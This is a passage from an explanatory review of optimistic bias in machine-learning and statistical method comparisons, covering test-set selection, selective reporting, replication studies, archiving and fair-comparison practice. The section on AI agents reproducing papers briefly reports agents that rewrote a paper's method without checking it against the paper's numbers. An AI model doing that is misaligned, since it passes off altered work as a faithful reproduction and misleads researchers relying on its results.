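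Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, found the same fault in their own software, Orcetra, which tries many models on a dataset and keeps the best. Orcetra had won on 57.1% of 513 datasets against two established tools. But it scored every candidate on the test set and reported the highest score, while the other tools used the test set once. It also ran for a median of 120 seconds on a 60-second budget, compared with 62 and 70 seconds for the other tools. When Zhang and Zhao corrected both faults and reran 143 of the datasets, Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and it was no longer significantly better than either tool.

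Zhang and Zhao found that choosing among candidates on the test set added only 0.27 points of accuracy, about a fifth of what they had predicted by assuming independent errors. Half of their classification test sets had at least 6,000 examples, and all candidates were tested on the same examples. The gain was still larger than Orcetra's original median lead of 0.10 points over the better of its two rivals. In a separate analysis of 104 datasets, choosing on the test set gave Orcetra five extra wins (4.8% of the datasets). Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the remaining fall to computing time.

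They also found that their first analysis had mistakenly merged two sets of runs, which raised the win rate from 57.1% to 61.2%. The later runs were meant to test a new feature, and Orcetra's wins on 131 regression datasets rose from 70 to 91, but the feature never produced the winning model. The computer had been busier during those runs, so the rivals, which kept closer to their time limits, tried fewer models and scored worse.

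### Why large shared test sets have held up

Thousands of researchers have used the same test sets for years on the most popular benchmarks, but studies reviewed by Liao and colleagues found little or no distortion from choosing on the test set, both on several well-known benchmarks and in more than 100 prediction competitions. Most of this evidence concerns classification, and Liao and colleagues warn that regression benchmarks may be more vulnerable.

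The formula suggests why. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, has 10,000 test images. Choosing the best of 1,000 equally good models that disagree on 10% of them would add only about 0.7 points. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that image classifiers of the time made very similar predictions, which lets researchers reuse a test set more often before the scores become misleading. A study that tests a varied collection of models on 200 new simulated examples has neither a large test set nor similar predictions to limit the gain.

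The formula also assumes that researchers choose from a fixed list. They can gain more by building on each success. Suppose they try ten changes, each of which alters whether the model is right on 4 of the 200 test examples but doesn't change its true accuracy. Picking the best single change would add about 1.5 points to the test score, while making the changes one after another and keeping each one that raises the score could add nearly 4.

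### Why this gain disappears on new data

A test score is the model's true accuracy plus a chance error, so choosing the highest score favours both accurate models and lucky ones. If all the models are equally accurate, only luck separates their scores. A fresh test set produces new errors that average zero, so the winner's advantage disappears on average.

Real candidates usually differ in true accuracy, so part of the winner's advantage remains on new data. Suppose the true accuracies of 20 models have a standard deviation of 1 point, and any two models disagree on 10% of examples. On 200 test examples, the model with the highest score would appear 3.5 points better than the average candidate, but only 1.0 of those points would remain on new data. With 10,000 examples, it would appear 1.9 points better, and 1.8 would remain.

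When researchers choose a model on a validation set, the winner's validation score is also too high, because the model won partly by luck. But that luck is specific to the validation examples, so when the researchers then score the chosen model once on a separate test set, they measure only the real part of the gain.

In Roth's experiments, picking the best of ten seeds raised AUC by 0.137 on samples of 50 rows, but by only 0.005 on samples of 10,000. Picking the best of several configurations on the test data still raised it by 0.039 at 10,000 rows. Roth compared the winner with a configuration picked at random, and some configurations, such as random forests, suit a dataset better than others. Much of the 0.039 gain was therefore real improvement rather than luck, and the researchers could have obtained it by choosing the configuration on a validation set instead of the test data.

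### What papers on SMOTE leave out

It is harder to measure how often published papers select their results, because readers don't see the results that authors leave out. Intharah and colleagues found some signs of selection in their November 2026 review of work based on SMOTE. They chose 76 papers they judged important rather than a random sample. AI systems extracted the data using the reviewers' written rules, and separate sessions repeated part of the work without seeing the first results. The two passes agreed on 84.2% of 1,706 values. The reviewers then corrected 13 values and filled in 112 blanks. A few counts could be slightly wrong, but they are good enough to show the scale of the problem in prominent papers.

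In 43 papers that compared a new method with SMOTE dataset by dataset, the authors listed 1,034 dataset entries, but 201 of them (19%) had no row in the comparison table. The missing entries came from 18 papers, with 123 from just three. Because a few papers contributed most of the missing entries, the 95% confidence interval for the 19% figure is wide, from 8% to 31%. A missing row doesn't prove that the authors hid a bad result, since they may have used the dataset only for an illustration. As a rough bound, if new methods won 79% of the reported entries, as they did in the review's decided comparisons, and lost every missing one, they would have won about 64% overall.

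Of the 57 papers that used SMOTE as a baseline, 13 gave only plots, averages or ranks, and another printed its scores only as averages over all datasets. Ranks don't show the size of a gain, and an average gain of 1 point over ten datasets could mean 1 point on each, or 10 on one and none on the others.

Some authors also copied their baseline scores, as in the case of the six matching columns. The QC-SMOTE paper took its baseline results from a paper on another variant, and one research group printed identical SMOTE scores for 20 datasets in two papers that used the same setup. Reusing scores is reasonable when the setups are identical, but readers can check that they are only if the authors say where the scores came from.

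The most direct evidence of selection is that in 35 of 71 studies, the authors chose the new method's configuration, or the amount of resampling, using results on the evaluation data. The share rose from 36% of studies before 2010 to 54% since 2021, although it was lower in a random sample of the wider literature. New methods also often have more settings to choose from. G-SMOTE's developers, for example, chose from 294 configurations of their SMOTE variant and 2 of SMOTE itself. If all the configurations were equally good and their errors independent, choosing the best of each on the evaluation data would favour the new method by about 2.3 standard errors. Real configurations overlap heavily, so the actual advantage would be smaller.

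Of the 69 studies that proposed a method, 68 reported that their method was the best overall. The exception was the only one whose authors had registered their plan in advance, but one study can't show that registration was the reason. As in research on fluid equations, authors may also have left unsuccessful methods unpublished.

### Selecting results for brevity

Authors can reasonably say that they have to select results, because nobody would read them all. The registered AINET plan had 128 scenarios, five methods and six measures, which makes 3,840 averages. Pawel and colleagues agree that selection can help the reader. It becomes misleading when authors choose the results that favour their method.

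Authors can avoid selective reporting by deciding which results to print before they see them, or by using a rule that doesn't depend on which method won, such as showing one easy, one typical and one difficult scenario. They can put the complete results in an appendix or a public archive, where Pawel and colleagues put theirs. They can then state in one sentence of the main text how many of the 128 scenarios the new method won. Simulated data contain no private information, so authors can usually share the data too.

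Another sentence can state how many generators, configurations, seeds and measures the authors tried, and which data they used to choose among them. Readers can then estimate the effect of selection themselves. If the researchers in the running example say they picked the best of 20 configurations on their 200 test examples, the table above shows that selection could account for between about two thirds and all of the 3.0-point gap. If they say they chose the configuration on a validation set and averaged ten training runs, readers can rule out both kinds of selection.

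Such a statement is only as accurate as the authors' records. Few people remember every run from months of development, so the software should log every test-set score automatically, including scores from abandoned runs.

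## Do reported gains hold up when others repeat the comparison?

New methods usually show smaller gains when people other than their inventors repeat the comparison, but they still beat older methods more often than not. The direct evidence comes from a few small studies, mostly in biostatistics. A smaller gain doesn't always mean the first paper was wrong, because people can repeat a study in several ways, and each exposes different faults.

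### Re-running, rebuilding and testing on new data

Researchers can repeat a comparison by re-running the original code, writing new code from the published description, or testing the claim on new data generators or datasets. Luijken, Lohmann and colleagues (2024), in *Replicability of simulation studies for the investigation of statistical methods*, call re-running the code "reproduction" and rebuilding the study "replication". Sauer (2025) notes in a dissertation, *Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods*, that other researchers use these words differently.

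Re-running the original code reproduces any unfairness in the comparison. If the researchers in the running example released their code and data, anyone could obtain their 92.0% again, but the baseline's 89.0% would still come from a different dataset. The table shows which faults each kind of repeat can expose.

| Fault in the original study | Re-running the code | Rebuilding from the description | Testing on new data |
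|---|---|---|---|
| Number copied wrongly into the paper | Yes | Usually | Rarely |
| Lucky seed or test set | Only with new seeds | Yes | Yes |
| Error in the code | Only if someone reads the code | Usually | Only with new code |
| Poorly tuned baseline | No | Only if someone retunes it | Only if someone retunes it |
| Data that suit the new method | No | No | Yes |

### New methods in their first paper and afterwards

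Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, measured how new methods perform in comparisons published after the paper that introduced them. The methods clean the raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks at about 450,000 places on human DNA. Suppose a paper introduces method B and reports that it beats an older method A. Later papers often compare A and B again, for example when introducing a method C. Their authors may favour C, but they have no stake in whether B beats A.

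Buchka and colleagues found 19 pairs of methods that had been compared both in the paper introducing the newer method and in at least one later paper. The newer method won 18 of the 19 comparisons (94.7%) in the introducing papers, but only 64.3% of 77 comparisons in the later ones. Many papers made several smaller comparisons, each on a different aspect of performance. When the researchers counted these separately, the newer method won 83.2% of 164 comparisons in the introducing papers and 61.2% of 667 in the later ones.

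Real progress can't explain the drop, because the same pairs appear on both sides, but it probably explains why the newer methods still won more than half of the later comparisons. The figures are rough, since the person who extracted the results knew which papers were which, and the analysis ignored the size of each win. The comparisons also overlap too much for ordinary confidence intervals to be valid.

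Buchka and colleagues suggest that a new method's advantage shrinks when others repeat the comparison because its developers report the datasets and measures on which it does well, know its settings better than a rival's, and look for a bug when it does badly but accept a rival's bad result. Some of the drop would occur anyway, because people tend to publish a method after a favourable first comparison, and part of that success is often luck.

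### The case for neutral comparisons

The statistician Anne-Laure Boulesteix and two colleagues had already argued in 2013, in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, that people with no stake in the result should compare methods. They found in a survey that researchers introducing a new method often reported that it was better than existing ones, but never that it was worse. They gave three reasons why such reports can be too optimistic. Researchers may search for a dataset on which their method wins, or choose a setting that enlarges its lead, such as a particular way of filtering the variables. They also tend to adjust the method to the datasets they use while developing it, which can happen even if they later report every result.

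A neutral comparison compares existing methods, none of which its authors developed. This removes the most obvious incentive to favour one method, but Sauer points out that such authors can still have favourites. Finding authors with the right skills is also difficult, because the people who know a method best often like it most. A team can include experts on each method, or ask each method's developers to check the settings used for it.

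### Testing each method under the other's design

A later study may change the data, the rival methods and the measures of success at once, which makes a drop in performance hard to explain. In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) therefore paired papers that introduced methods for the same task and tested each method under the other paper's design. (Nießl is Sauer's former name, and the experiment is part of the dissertation.) The papers needed public code that ran without errors, and so few had it that the team stopped after finding two for each of two tasks.

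In one task, methods had to find genes whose activity differs between two groups of simulated samples, and the researchers scored them by AUC. Two methods, SFMEB and MBCdeg, each did well under the design used in its own paper but poorly under the other's. SFMEB had the highest median AUC in 13 of the 15 settings in its own design, but did worse than every competitor in 17 of MBCdeg's 24 settings. MBCdeg came last in 10 of SFMEB's 15 settings.

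The rankings changed a lot when the data changed, but hardly at all when only the competing methods did. SFMEB's developers had mostly simulated a single sample per group and included genes that are active in only one group. MBCdeg's developers had simulated three samples per group and left out such genes.

The other task was to sort cancer patients into subtypes using real data. One test of success was whether survival differed significantly between the subtypes. The method PINSPlus passed this test on 25 of the 34 datasets in its own paper, more than any competitor. But on the 10 datasets from the paper that introduced NEMO, it was among the three worst methods by the same test.

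All 10 of those cancer types were also among the original 34, and PINSPlus had passed the test on 9 of them. The two teams had prepared the data differently, so, as with Meta-World, data from the same source posed a different problem. For one type of measurement, NEMO's developers kept 5,000 variables per dataset, while PINSPlus's developers kept more than 360,000 in some datasets.

Of the four methods, only NEMO still beat its competitors under the other design. Its developers had reused the design of their own earlier comparison of existing methods, so they had less opportunity to choose one that suited NEMO. This may explain why NEMO still did better, but one case isn't enough to establish that.

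Nießl and colleagues also re-ran each paper's code before exchanging the designs, and all four papers' main conclusions held. But in SFMEB's code, a default option in a software package had replaced some AUC values with one minus the correct value, which raised the scores of some competitors. Re-running the code repeated this error, and correcting it increased SFMEB's lead in its own design.

Nießl and colleagues offer four explanations for the drops. Developers may choose a study design that suits their method, or adapt the method to the design. Other researchers may choose worse settings for the method than its developers would, and a later study may test it on problems it was not meant for. Nießl and colleagues don't assume that any of the four teams chose a design to favor its own method, though they can't rule it out. Four methods are too few to show how common such drops are.

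MBCdeg's developers later explained, in a 2023 preprint that Sauer quotes, that they had claimed high performance because "a new method needs to have some merits in order to be accepted". The published version leaves this sentence out.

### When a smaller gain is not an error

Developers can reply that a later study tested their method outside its intended range. This is plausible for SFMEB. Most methods for its task first correct for differences between samples, but SFMEB doesn't. Its developers included data on which such corrections tend to go wrong. MBCdeg's developers did not, so SFMEB's main strength made no difference in their comparison. It is also unclear whether MBCdeg was meant for genes that are active in only one group.

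Sauer argues that this makes bias very hard to prove. Several neutral teams would have to answer exactly the same question as the first paper and be as skilled in every method as its authors. Papers seldom define their question precisely enough for that, and suitable teams would be hard to find.

The developers' reply is convincing if the first paper stated the limits. If it claimed the method was better in general, the claim was too broad, even if every number was correct. Developers who state the limits only after a bad result could explain away any failure.

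Researchers can often work out why a lead shrank by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a paper reports a lead of 3.0 points from a fair comparison. If the lead falls to 0.5 points on fresh data from the same generator, with the same code and settings, the reason is probably chance or selection, and it can't be that the method has a narrow range of use. If the lead stays near 3.0 points on the fresh data but falls to 0.5 on data from other generators, the method does have a narrow range. If the developers get 3.0 points and outsiders get 0.5 on the same data, the two teams probably chose different settings.

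A smaller gain in a repeat comparison may not contradict the first result. With test sets of only 200 examples, a measured gap of 3.0 points is compatible with a true gap of 0.5.

### Rebuilding simulation studies from their descriptions

*It's time! Ten reasons to start replicating simulation studies* (Lohmann, Astivia and colleagues, 2022) argues that simulation studies need replication like any other experiment, because one study can influence thousands of later analyses. For example, a 1996 simulation study led to a popular rule that a logistic regression needs at least ten events, such as deaths, for each variable in the model. The study had been cited more than 7,900 times by 2023, but a replication published in 2016 did not support the rule.

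Luijken and colleagues organised teams of trained researchers who tried to rebuild eight simulation studies of statistical methods from their descriptions. The studies dated from 2004 to 2012, each had at least 1,650 citations, and none came with usable public code or data. The teams reproduced the results of three studies almost perfectly and of four in part, and they had to give up on one. Each attempt took an estimated 40 hours or more.

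The study they gave up on examined when researchers can relax the ten-events rule. Following its description, the team arrived at 10,176 combinations of settings, but the paper mentions 9,328. The paper also gives the correlation between a yes-or-no variable and the other variables without explaining how to produce it.

The partial replications had smaller problems. In one study, the stated coefficients did not produce the stated properties of the data. Another relied on a web page that no longer held the necessary values, so the replication team left out one of nine methods. The same paper gave no rule for handling failed runs, and the team chose to repeat 13,264 of them, or 1.6% of all runs. Some original studies used commercial software, and the free replacements sometimes gave different results.

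When the teams could rebuild a study, their results mostly agreed with the original. In the study of nine methods, for example, the remaining eight compared with one another much as they had before. This suggests that serious coding errors were uncommon in these studies, but it doesn't show that the comparisons were fair, because the teams did not judge whether the original methods were appropriate. The AINET study could have left out the elastic net and still passed the same check, as long as the paper fully described the altered version.

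The eight studies are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to give a general success rate. However, the missing details were often easy to supply. All the original authors replied when the teams wrote to them afterwards, and at least some of the code was found for four of the studies.

### Repeats of machine-learning papers

In one large attempt to reproduce machine learning research, Raff (2019), working alone, tried to implement methods from 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code (*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*). Raff succeeded with 162 of them (63.5%). Success was more common when a paper was easy to read and specified its hyperparameters, and when its authors answered questions. The year of publication made no clear difference.

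Raff counted a paper as reproduced if the new code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. A speedup only had to be of the same order of magnitude as the one claimed, so a measured speedup of 300 times could confirm a claim of 700 times. As a last resort, Raff accepted scores within 10% of the published ones. By that standard, a score of 83% would confirm the 92.0% in the running example, even though 83% is well below the baseline. Raff's success rate of 63.5% therefore doesn't mean that 63.5% of small gains were real.

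Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of 22 highly cited AI papers from 2012 to 2016. They reproduced 6 fully and 5 in part. They at least partly reproduced 6 of the 7 papers that shared code and data, but only 5 of the 15 that shared data alone. With so few papers, an exact test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.06.

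Problems with data were especially damaging. Gundersen and colleagues failed to reproduce any of the five papers that described a dataset different from the version online, or any of the four that did not explain how the data were split into training, validation and test sets.

Sharing has become more common since then. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) analysed 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences and estimated that the share of reproducible empirical work rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. It inferred these figures from how well the papers were documented and from success rates in earlier replication work, without testing the papers themselves.

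### AI agents that repeat experiments

AI agents have made some comparisons much easier to repeat. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) report in *RECLAIM* that recent models score near the maximum on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents re-run released code that is known to work. They gave four agents a harder test, using 100 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference. For each paper, an agent had to reproduce one chosen result within a stated tolerance, and another language model checked its logs and outputs.

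The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers released with code, data and trained models. Without the trained models, the best rate was 27%, and without code it was 15%. The average cost was about $12 per attempt, or $66 per confirmed reproduction. The study left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, so stronger agents would probably do better.

*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI agents, including some that use models from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 93 experiments from fields such as optics, chemistry and robotics. Most of the experiments run in specialised simulators. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, earned 59% of the available marks on average but fully reproduced only 13 experiments (14%). The ten agents averaged about 62% each for building and running the experiments, but only 43% for showing that the results supported the paper's claim.

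These failures show the limits of the agents, not that 86% of the papers are wrong, because experts had already completed every *PAPERBENCHX* task. The *RECLAIM* evidence is less clear. In 76 of its 400 attempts, an agent followed the method faithfully but got a result outside the tolerance. No person had repeated the experiments on the same computers, so Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether the agent, chance or the paper was responsible. In another 63 attempts, the agent rewrote the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

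Agents have also rebuilt social science analyses without the original code. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), more than 40% of the coefficients and standard errors that the strongest models produced matched the originals exactly after rounding, but reproducing whole tables and papers remained difficult.

If an agent reproduces a result, that is good evidence that the result can be obtained again, provided someone checks how the agent did it. If the agent fails, that is a reason to look more closely. Salunkhe and colleagues describe a 2026 challenge to reproduce conference papers in which the organisers accepted a claim that a paper was false only after checking it.

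### Why a seed is not enough

In principle, simulated data should be the easiest kind to reproduce, because a computer can generate them again. Doing so can require more than the code and the random seed, although people often assume those are enough. The seed only fixes the starting point of a sequence of random-looking numbers, and the dataset also depends on how the software produces that sequence and how the data generator uses it.

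Suppose a program that simulates data draws a random number for each example and gives the example a random label if the number is below 0.1. With one seed, the sequence begins 0.31, 0.82, 0.07, 0.55, so the third example gets a random label. If a new version of the program uses the first number to shuffle the features, the remaining numbers each move up one place. The second example then gets the random label instead, so the same seed produces a different dataset.

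In 2019, version 3.6.0 of the statistical language R changed how its standard sampling function turns random numbers into choices. A script that used the function to split a dataset could therefore put different examples in the test set after the update, even with the same random seed.

Researchers can often repeat a comparison using a different draw from the same generator, because the results should agree within sampling noise. Luijken and colleagues count this as reproduction, and note that a new seed can reveal whether the original researchers picked a lucky one. SFMEB's developers gave neither a seed nor software versions, but Nießl and colleagues still got very similar results in 12 of its 15 settings. A wrong parameter is usually a bigger problem than a missing seed because it changes the task. Researchers need the exact dataset when they want to score an old model again or pair a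 new model's predictions with the baseline's.

### What to archive

The simplest way to preserve a dataset is to save it. A test set of 10,000 examples with 20 numerical features takes up about 1.6 megabytes. Other researchers also need the generator so they can draw new datasets and vary the conditions. The table lists what they need and what can go wrong without it.

| Item to archive | What can happen without it |
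|---|---|
| Generator code | Luijken and colleagues knew a correlation but not how to produce it |
| Every parameter, including those left at their defaults | They counted 10,176 combinations of settings instead of 9,328 |
| Seeds for the data, the split and the training | Nobody can recreate the same data or training runs |
| Versions of the simulator, libraries and programming language | Researchers can't rerun an early version of Meta-World |
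| Data preparation and the exact split | Gundersen and colleagues failed on all four papers that didn't describe the split |
| Rules for failed runs | A replication team had to choose its own rule for 13,264 runs |
| The datasets and each model's predictions | Nobody can make a paired comparison with the old baseline |

When a simulator produces too much data to store, researchers can archive the test set and a complete copy of the software environment. Commercial simulators may not allow copying, so saving the data matters more. Luijken and colleagues recommend permanent links because several of the web addresses they needed no longer worked.

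Before publishing an archive, authors can check that it is complete with the procedure *PAPERBENCHX* uses to grade its agents. *PAPERBENCHX* deletes all earlier outputs, copies only the submitted files into a fresh environment without internet access, and runs the whole experiment with one command. If the command fails or gives a different result, either something is missing from the archive or the result varies from run to run, and the authors are best placed to find out which.

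## What should a fair comparison include?

In a fair comparison, researchers put equal effort into both methods and score them on the same new data, under rules they chose before seeing the results. Lones advises newcomers to implement every model afresh, tune each to the same degree, evaluate each several times, and test whether the difference is significant.

### The steps in order

1. State the claim and the smallest gain that would matter, because these determine how much data and how many training runs the study needs.
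2. Fix the generators, methods, measures and rule for failed runs, so that nobody can choose them later to suit the results.
3. Run the baseline on the original data and compare its score with the published one, since a large difference points to a mistake in the code, settings or data.
4. Give every method the same tuning budget and choose its settings on validation data, so that extra tuning can't explain the gain.
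5. Generate a large new test set and score every method on it, because a small one leaves a margin of error of several points.
6. Train each method many times, on a new training set each time, because a claim about a method concerns its average over training runs.
7. Report the difference with its confidence interval and list every condition tried, so that readers can judge both chance and selection.
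8. Archive the datasets, predictions and code, so that other people can repeat the comparison or add a method to it.

Because the researchers in the running example changed the data, they should compare the methods on both the original and the modified version.

*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel, 2026) compares two new methods with four existing ones, partly on 21 semi-synthetic datasets. The methods predict a number while keeping the average prediction similar across values of a sensitive attribute. The researchers divided the data the same way for every method, chose all settings on a validation set and reported results on a separate test set. The new methods learned to predict the outcome from only some of the labelled training examples, while the existing methods used all of them, so extra training data can't explain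 any advantage the new methods show. The researchers also had to simplify one existing method, which would otherwise have needed 3.57 trillion grid points for a ten-dimensional attribute, so its score may understate what its developers could achieve.

### Planning a simulation study with ADEMP

In *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, Morris, White and Crowther (2017) offer a scheme for planning a simulation study, called ADEMP: aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures. An estimand is the quantity an analysis tries to estimate, such as the effect of a drug. If a study has a different target, such as prediction, the researchers state that instead. A plan for the running example could look like this.

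| Part of the plan | Decision |
|---|---|
| Aims | Find out whether the new method is at least 1 point more accurate than the baseline |
| Data-generating mechanisms | The original and modified generators, with the same training-set size |
| Estimand or other target | Prediction of the class of new examples |
| Methods | The new method, the baseline, several established classifiers and one trivial classifier |
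| Performance measures | Difference in average accuracy over training runs, with its 95% interval, and the share of failed runs |

Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 articles picked at random from those in the 2015 volume of *Statistics in Medicine* that included a simulation study. Of these, 93 contained no mention of the uncertainty that comes from running a limited number of simulations. Only four included any reason for the number run, and one of those reasons was mainly computing time. Of the 97 studies that generated data from a probability model, 69 did not base its parameters on real data. Practice may have improved since 2015, but the journal is for statisticians, who should know the risks better than most.

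Morris and colleagues advise researchers to vary several properties of the generator together, because a method may fail only when two difficulties coincide. If the full grid takes too long, researchers can vary one property at a time, predict the result for an untested combination, and run that combination to check the prediction. In the running example, they might vary label noise and the number of features separately, then predict the gap between the methods when both are high. If the prediction is badly wrong, they need to test more combinations.

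Researchers should choose the rule for handling failed runs as carefully as they choose the data generator. Bartoš and colleagues compare three options. Researchers can discard every dataset on which any method failed, which compares all methods on the same datasets but also discards usable results. If ten methods each fail independently on 5% of datasets, only about 60% of the datasets remain. Discarding only the failed method's own results avoids this loss, but favours methods that fail on hard datasets. Researchers can also substitute the result of a simpler method, which resembles what a user would do, but the score then partly reflects the substitute's performance. Bartoš and colleagues recommend reporting the failure rate and the results under more than one rule. Researchers should still name one rule in advance as the main one, so that they can't choose the rule that most favours their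 method after seeing the results.

Reusing random numbers across simulated datasets can also invalidate every interval, because the runs are no longer independent. Suppose each dataset uses four random numbers, but the program starts each new dataset only one place further along the sequence. The second dataset then repeats three of the first one's four numbers. To avoid this, Morris and colleagues advise setting the seed once at the start. They also advise recording the generator's state before each repetition, so that anyone can recreate a failed run. Researchers who run simulations in parallel can use separate streams of random numbers, which can't overlap.

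### How many training runs a claim needs

Suppose the researchers in the running example train each method ten times, each time on a new training set, and test every run on 10,000 new examples. If accuracy again has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the 95% margin of error for the gap in average accuracy is about ±1.4 points.

The formula for the number of test examples has an equivalent for training runs:

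runs of each method ≈ 2 × 7.84 × (standard deviation)²/gain²

Detecting a true 1-point gain with 80% power therefore takes about 36 runs of each method, and detecting a 0.5-point gain takes about 141. The table shows what the researchers may claim at each budget if they measure a gain of 3.0 points or 1.0 point.

| Runs of each method | 95% margin | True gain detected with 80% power | Claim if the measured gain is 3.0 | Claim if the measured gain is 1.0 |
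|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unknown | Unknown | This trained model is more accurate | This trained model is more accurate |
| 5 | ±2.2 | 3.0 | The method is better, by an uncertain amount | None |
| 10 | ±1.4 | 2.0 | It is better by at least 1 point | None |
| 36 | ±0.7 | 1.0 | It is better by at least 2 points | It is better, perhaps only slightly |
| 141 | ±0.4 | 0.5 | It is better by at least 2.5 points | It is better by at least half a point |

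Researchers can also use the interval to show that a gain is too small to matter, if they decided beforehand how large a gain would matter. If 36 runs of each method give a gap of 0.2 points, the interval runs from −0.5 to 0.9, which rules out a gain of 1 point. With ten runs, the same gap would have an interval from −1.2 to 1.6, and the researchers couldn't claim to know whether the new method is better.

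Training both methods on the same simulated training sets reduces the number of runs needed to detect a gain. If their scores have a correlation of 0.6 across those sets, the number falls from 36 to about 16 for a 1-point gain, and from 141 to about 58 for a 0.5-point gain.

These budgets depend on a standard deviation that researchers must estimate from a pilot study. A pilot with ten runs of each method might give an estimate of 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 2.2. The number of runs needed to detect a 1-point gain could therefore be anywhere from 20 to 77, so it is safer to plan for more than 36. The main study also needs a new seed. Pawel and colleagues point out that if researchers enlarge a study and rerun it with the old seed, the first part of the data will repeat the pilot, and any luck in the pilot will carry over.

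If researchers test the new method against four baselines and claim success when it beats any of them, they should correct for having four chances to win by luck. The simplest correction Lones describes, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0125. If they claim that the new method beats all four baselines, they need no correction, because every test has to succeed.

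### When training is too expensive to repeat

Running both methods 36 times each may take an hour for a small classifier. On the fifty Meta-World tasks, one run takes 25 hours, so the same 72 runs would take 1,800 hours on a single graphics processor. Developers of a large language model may have the budget for only one full training run.

Some researchers also object to the rules. Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, agrees that it is good to check whether a result is stable, but complains of "statistics creep" in a major conference's requirements. Such rules can take more effort than they are worth when the effect is large. If a new method wins by 20 points and accuracy varies by 1.5 points between runs, three runs of each method are enough.

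Researchers can reasonably do fewer training runs when each one is expensive, but they then have less evidence that the learning method itself is better. If they can train only once, they can still score the trained model on a large test set and claim that this model is better than another. That may be all that people who will use the model need to know.

They can also estimate the variation between runs by training smaller models repeatedly. This is better than no estimate, but both the variation and the gain may change as models grow. The speedups over AdamW, for example, shrank in larger models.

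If a method takes too much computation because there are many datasets, not because the model is large, Bartoš and colleagues suggest running it on a random subsample of the datasets. This widens the interval, but random selection prevents researchers from choosing the datasets that suit their method.

### Registering the plan

If researchers register their plan before the main study, as the inventors of AINET did, readers can see which results they planned and which they added later. Pawel and colleagues recommend archiving the plan on GitHub, OSF or Zenodo and note that authors can reuse much of its text in the final paper.

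Pawel and colleagues argue that registering a plan still leaves room for exploration and unforeseen problems, because researchers can run a pilot first, disclose it, and amend the plan as long as they date and explain each change. This is especially easy with simulated data, since a team can explore on one set of datasets, write the plan, and then generate new datasets for the main comparison. The team can still report the exploratory results in the paper, labelled as exploratory.

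The more serious objection is that researchers can register a plan after they know the results. A clinical trial would be hard to run secretly first because it takes years and involves many people, but a simulation can finish overnight on one person's computer. Pawel and colleagues concede that requiring registration could not stop researchers from trying designs until they find one they like and then writing the plan. They cite evidence that registration prevents questionable practices in other fields, but say it is unclear whether it does so in simulation studies. They recommend it anyway because it makes studies more transparent.

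As a partial safeguard, someone outside the team could supply a new seed after registration. Results that depended on a lucky draw would then tend to disappear. The outsider would also need to choose some of the generator's settings, because a new seed would not remove results that depended on a carefully chosen generator.

### Hiding which method is which

Blinded analysis makes it harder for researchers to favour a method while they process the results. Pawel and colleagues suggest shuffling the methods' names. The researchers in the running example would see results for methods A and B, decide how to treat failed runs and unusual scores, finish the analysis program, and only then learn which method is theirs. Particle physicists routinely use blinding for the same reason. Blinding also makes late changes to a plan more believable, because the researchers didn't know which method the changes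 would help.

In a stricter form, one research group simulates the data and an independent group analyses them, as in a 2020 study cited by Pawel and colleagues. This also prevents the analysts from exploiting knowledge of how the data were generated.

Shuffling the methods' names may do little to hide which is which if one method is ten times slower or fails in a recognisable way. Blinding also comes too late to correct a badly tuned baseline or a data generator that suits the new method. Pawel and colleagues give reasons to expect blinding to help, but do not measure how much it changes the results of simulation studies.

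### Benchmarks that separate methods from generators

Even with a registered plan and blinded analysis, the developers of a method usually still choose the data they test it on. Bartoš and colleagues propose living synthetic benchmarks, which would take that choice away. Organisers first collect a field's existing methods, data generators and performance measures, and run every method on data from every generator. After that, anyone with a new method runs it on the existing datasets and submits the results. Anyone with a new generator runs the existing methods on its data, and reviewers examine new generators as carefully as new methods.

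When a benchmark's organisers store the datasets and each method's result on every one, developers can submit a new method without rerunning the earlier ones. Reusing the old scores is sound because they come from the same versions of the datasets, and researchers can make paired comparisons. However, if someone ran a baseline badly, its score stays too low until someone submits a better version.

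Bartoš and colleagues built a prototype for methods that correct for publication bias. Researchers are more likely to publish studies with significant or favourable results, so an average of published studies tends to exaggerate an effect. The team listed 25 major simulation studies of these methods, published between 1984 and 2024. Most covered only a few of the methods and generators, so their results were hard to combine.

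For the prototype, they took four sets of generators that another team had gathered in 2021, simulated the data again, recomputed every method's results and added two newer methods. One of the newer methods, p-uniform\*, did about as well as similar methods on two of the sets but behaved erratically on the others, probably because some simulated datasets contained few or no non-significant studies. Developers who tested it only on the first two sets would have missed this weakness.

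People who run a benchmark can also influence the ranking through their choice of measures. Bartoš and colleagues used only generators written by other researchers, but they added a measure of how much more often a method reports an effect when one exists than when none does. Almost every method did badly on it except RoBMA, which Bartoš helped to develop. They disclose this connection.

Bartoš and colleagues also warn that developers may fit their methods to the leaderboard. Because the stored datasets are public, a team can keep adjusting a method until its average score is high. Contributors can also shift the average by adding similar generators. If a method leads on three of ten generators and someone adds ten near-copies of one of those three, it will lead on 13 of 20. Organisers could detect a method fitted to the stored datasets by scoring it on newly drawn ones, but they would need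 new generators to detect one fitted to the existing generators.

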